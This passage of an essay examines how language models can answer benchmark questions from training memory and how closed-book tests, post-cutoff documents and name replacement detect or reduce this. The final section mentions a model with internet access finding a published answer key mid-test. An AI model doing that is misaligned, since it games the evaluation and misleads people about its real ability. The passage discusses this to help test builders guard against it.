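| Generator wrote from memory | The model can answer without reading, or the document doesn't support the key | Little if the answer is true, but the question no longer tests knowledge of the document |
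| Model trained on the published test | It can repeat the answer without reading | It can repeat the answer without knowing the subject |
| Model trained on the generator's output | It may have practised very similar questions | It may have learned the answers in other words |

Keeping a test private stops developers from training on its questions and answers, but not on the source documents. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test built from published case reports. Models may already have been trained on the reports, so the test is "contaminated upon creation". A law firm's unpublished contracts are much safer, as long as the company running the generator doesn't train on its customers' inputs.

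### The closed-book test

A closed-book test shows how much a model can answer without the document. The builder asks the questions alone and compares the score with guessing. Suppose a test has 200 questions about public inspection notices, each with four options. Guessing would get about 50 right. If a model gets 80 right without seeing any notice, then:

```
share known = (closed-book score - guessing rate) / (1 - guessing rate)
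            = (0.40 - 0.25) / (1 - 0.25)
            = 0.20
```

The model did as well as if it knew 40 answers and guessed the other 160, getting 40 of those right. Luck is very unlikely to explain this score on 200 questions. On a test of only 20 questions, 8 right answers would also be 40%, but a model that guessed every answer would do at least that well about 10% of the time. For an open-ended question about Ana Ruiz's exact rent, the chance of guessing right is close to zero, so even a few right answers need an explanation.

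Known answers also hide differences between RAG systems. Suppose the answering model knows a share k of the answers, and the search finds the right passage for a share r of the questions. If the model always answers correctly when it has the passage and never guesses, then:

```
score = k + (1 - k) × r
```

When the model can't answer any of the questions without the passages, a system that finds 90% of the passages scores 90%, and one that finds 70% scores 70%. When the model can already answer 60% of the questions, the systems score 96% and 88%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8.

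Models can answer many of the questions in older tests without the documents. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three of these tests to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, and the models answered 31–82% of the questions correctly. The researchers expect these scores to rise as developers train on the tests, an effect they call benchmark aging, but they didn't follow a test over time.

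A model may decline to answer a question even when it could guess correctly, so a builder should require an answer to every question. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a first closed-book run suggested that the model had no useful knowledge. When the prompt required a best guess, the model answered 67% of the questions based on Wikipedia correctly, but still almost none of those in one set about financial figures.

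A closed-book score doesn't measure whether a model ignores a document it has been given. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite questions so that the original answers should no longer be right, while leaving the documents unchanged. On HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, eight models still gave the original answer 13–40% of the time. Faulty rewrites or careless reading may explain some of these replies, but memory is a plausible cause of many. A model that remembers an old version of a contract could make the same mistake with an amended one.

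### New wording, old facts

A common way to look for contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the model remembered the older material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that this check can fail on generated questions. They had o4-mini write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers, each needing more than five steps of reasoning. On average, eight models scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs.

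The team then blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked models to fill them in. This time, three models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse on the newer papers. On an earlier collection of papers, three other models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse. These drops are small, but they suggest the models remembered some of the older abstracts.

A second experiment used 40 papers known to be in OLMo2's public training data. The team estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents had influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones.

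I think this is partly good news for generated tests, because having read a paper may help very little with a question that requires a long derivation. But it also means that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a model hasn't seen the sources, as Zhang and colleagues stress. Rewording does less for short factual questions. On dated events from Wikipedia, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop only from 7.6 points to 5.0. A model that remembers the $2,400 can answer a question about the Delmar Foods fine however the builder words it.

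### Documents newer than the model

To keep the facts new as well, a builder can use documents published after the model's cutoff. *YourBench*'s TEMPORA-0325 collection has 7,368 public documents from after 1 March 2025, including government, legal, medical and news texts. A model whose training data ended before that date can't have read them.

This protection weakens as newer models are released with later training cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of model specifications, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives one of June 2026. Neither company says that it trained on TEMPORA-0325, but both cutoffs are late enough that it could have. The collection's developers also published more than 150,000 questions and answers based on it, so newer models may have been trained on the test items as well as the documents.

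Training cutoffs can move quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model of that name was released on 9 June 2026 with training data up to January. Claude Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later with data up to June. A test made from March 2026 documents would therefore be too recent for Claude Fable 5's training data, but may be covered by Claude Fable 5.1's.

Published cutoff dates can also be misleading. Anthropic's page on Fable 5.1 lists a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but this is the "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says Haiku's training data runs to July 2025. A builder who relied on the February date would wrongly conclude that Haiku could not have seen any of TEMPORA-0325.

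### A new test every day

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process so that anyone can make a fresh test from the day's news. The program collects articles from the previous 24 hours, and GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each. Given a second prompt, the model then checks the questions and rejects any that mention "the article", have unclear dates, fail to name people or organisations, or are otherwise vague. On 22 March 2025, the program produced 2,350 questions for $4.21, including $1.73 for checking.

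Human reviewers found 92% of 200 questions clear, and the answers in a separate sample all matched the articles. The closed-book results were less reassuring, even though the news was too recent to be in the models' training data. I used the formula above for the table, with a guessing rate of 25%.

| Model family | Smallest model, closed-book | Share known | Largest model, closed-book | Share known |
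|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 31.1% | 8% | 54.0% | 39% |
| Llama | 26.6% | 2% | 57.2% | 43% |
| Qwen | 28.2% | 4% | 56.3% | 42% |

New articles contain many old facts. One question asked in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957), and another asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. Two of the four birth dates offered for Foreman were after 2000, so a model could rule them out without knowing the right one. "Share known" therefore includes answers reached by elimination as well as from memory.

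The question-checking agent looks for unclear questions, and none of its listed criteria covers questions about old facts. The generator is instructed to write questions that only a reader of the article could answer, but the scores show that it often failed to do so. A closed-book filter, which removes questions a model can answer without the article, would catch more of these failures. The model needs to try each question several times with the options in a different order, because otherwise lucky guesses would remove about a quarter of the good questions.

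OKBench is still useful for testing retrieval. Most models above about four billion parameters reached roughly 95% when given the article, so retrieval could add almost 40 points even for the largest. But a daily test is new only for a while, and its difficulty may change with the news. Li and colleagues give each version an identifier with the date, generator and settings, so people can compare models on the same questions.

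### New names and random values

An invented fact has no older version that a model could have seen in training. Roig can generate a new set of leases and answers by changing RIKER's random seed, the number that determines the names, dates and amounts. A language model that invents material from memory is less reliable. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write passages, questions and answers from scratch, and told it to use new entities and ask questions that required the passage. One question still asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which the tested model already knew. In another case, GPT-4o-mini invented a guitarist called Alex Chen for a band called The Echoes, but the tested model answered Vic Briggs, who played in a real band of that name.

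Their own method, SeedRG, starts with an existing question and passage. A model replaces each name in the question, passage and answer with an invented one of the same type. The program then asks the new question three times without the passage and rejects it if any reply contains the right answer. The table shows accuracy without any documents and with the right ones, for HotpotQA and two kinds of questions modelled on it.

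| Questions | GPT-5, without | GPT-5, with | Claude Sonnet 4.5, without | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 83.8% | 45.9% | 93.2% | 31.1% | 81.1% |
| Written from scratch | 19.0% | 69.0% | 31.0% | 78.0% | 18.0% | 64.0% |
| Names replaced | 1.4% | 43.2% | 13.5% | 73.0% | 4.1% | 51.4% |

Replacing the names eliminated most of the correct closed-book answers. But even with the correct documents, GPT-5 then got only 43.2% right, about half its original score. It may have relied on memory before, or the replacements may have damaged some questions or answers. People would have to check the answer keys to find out, because the closed-book filter, like the difficulty filter described earlier, keeps items with wrong keys.

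Liu and colleagues conclude that SeedRG reveals differences between RAG systems that the old tests did not show, but the evidence for a clearer ranking is mixed and comes from tests of at most 100 questions each. With GPT-5, the gap between the best and worst of four systems grew from 3 points to 18 on HotpotQA but shrank from 19 points to 10 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it also shrank with the other two models.

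### Published tests and model-written training data

Developers sometimes train on published tests by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in the public training data of Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in that programming test. The cause is less clear here because the tasks come from public code, which the models could have read before the test existed.

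Reworded copies are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training texts that pose the same task as a test question, or supply its solution, in different words. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. Many MBPP tasks are as basic as flattening a nested list, so some of these matches are inevitable. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together removed 10.9%.

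The team also measured the effect on scores by training models on data in which 4 of every 10,000 items were reworded questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Scores on the other half rose by 10–11 points. The team took the 4-in-10,000 rate from real training data but had found no copies of MuSR itself there, so the experiment shows only that such a rise could happen.

This result also shows a limit of regeneration. A model trained on last month's questions from a generator may do better on this month's, even though every name and amount is new. For RIKER, part of such a gain might be a real improvement at reading leases and part familiarity with RIKER's templates.

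Spiesberger and colleagues counted matches regardless of who wrote the text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looked only at model-written training text. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents, or 0.057%, shared a run of ten words with a test question. The paper calls this negligible. I would be more careful, because a few thousand documents could still cover a whole test, and the count leaves out reworded questions. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, found that existing detectors scored only 0.17–0.49 out of 1 on reworded contamination.

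No study seems to have trained a model on one generator's output and then tested it on questions the same generator wrote from new documents, so the size of this effect on document-based tests is unknown.

A rising score doesn't show whether models saw the test questions in training either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best results on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer programming test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models could explain much of that rise without contamination.

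### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access can also find a published answer key during the test, even if it never saw the key in training. Angulo and colleagues treat this separately because it depends on the particular run. A model that finds the key in one run can't do so in another with the network switched off. Closed-book tests without web access therefore can't detect this. For a RAG test, the builder should limit the search to the chosen documents and read the logs for signs that the model reached the answer key.
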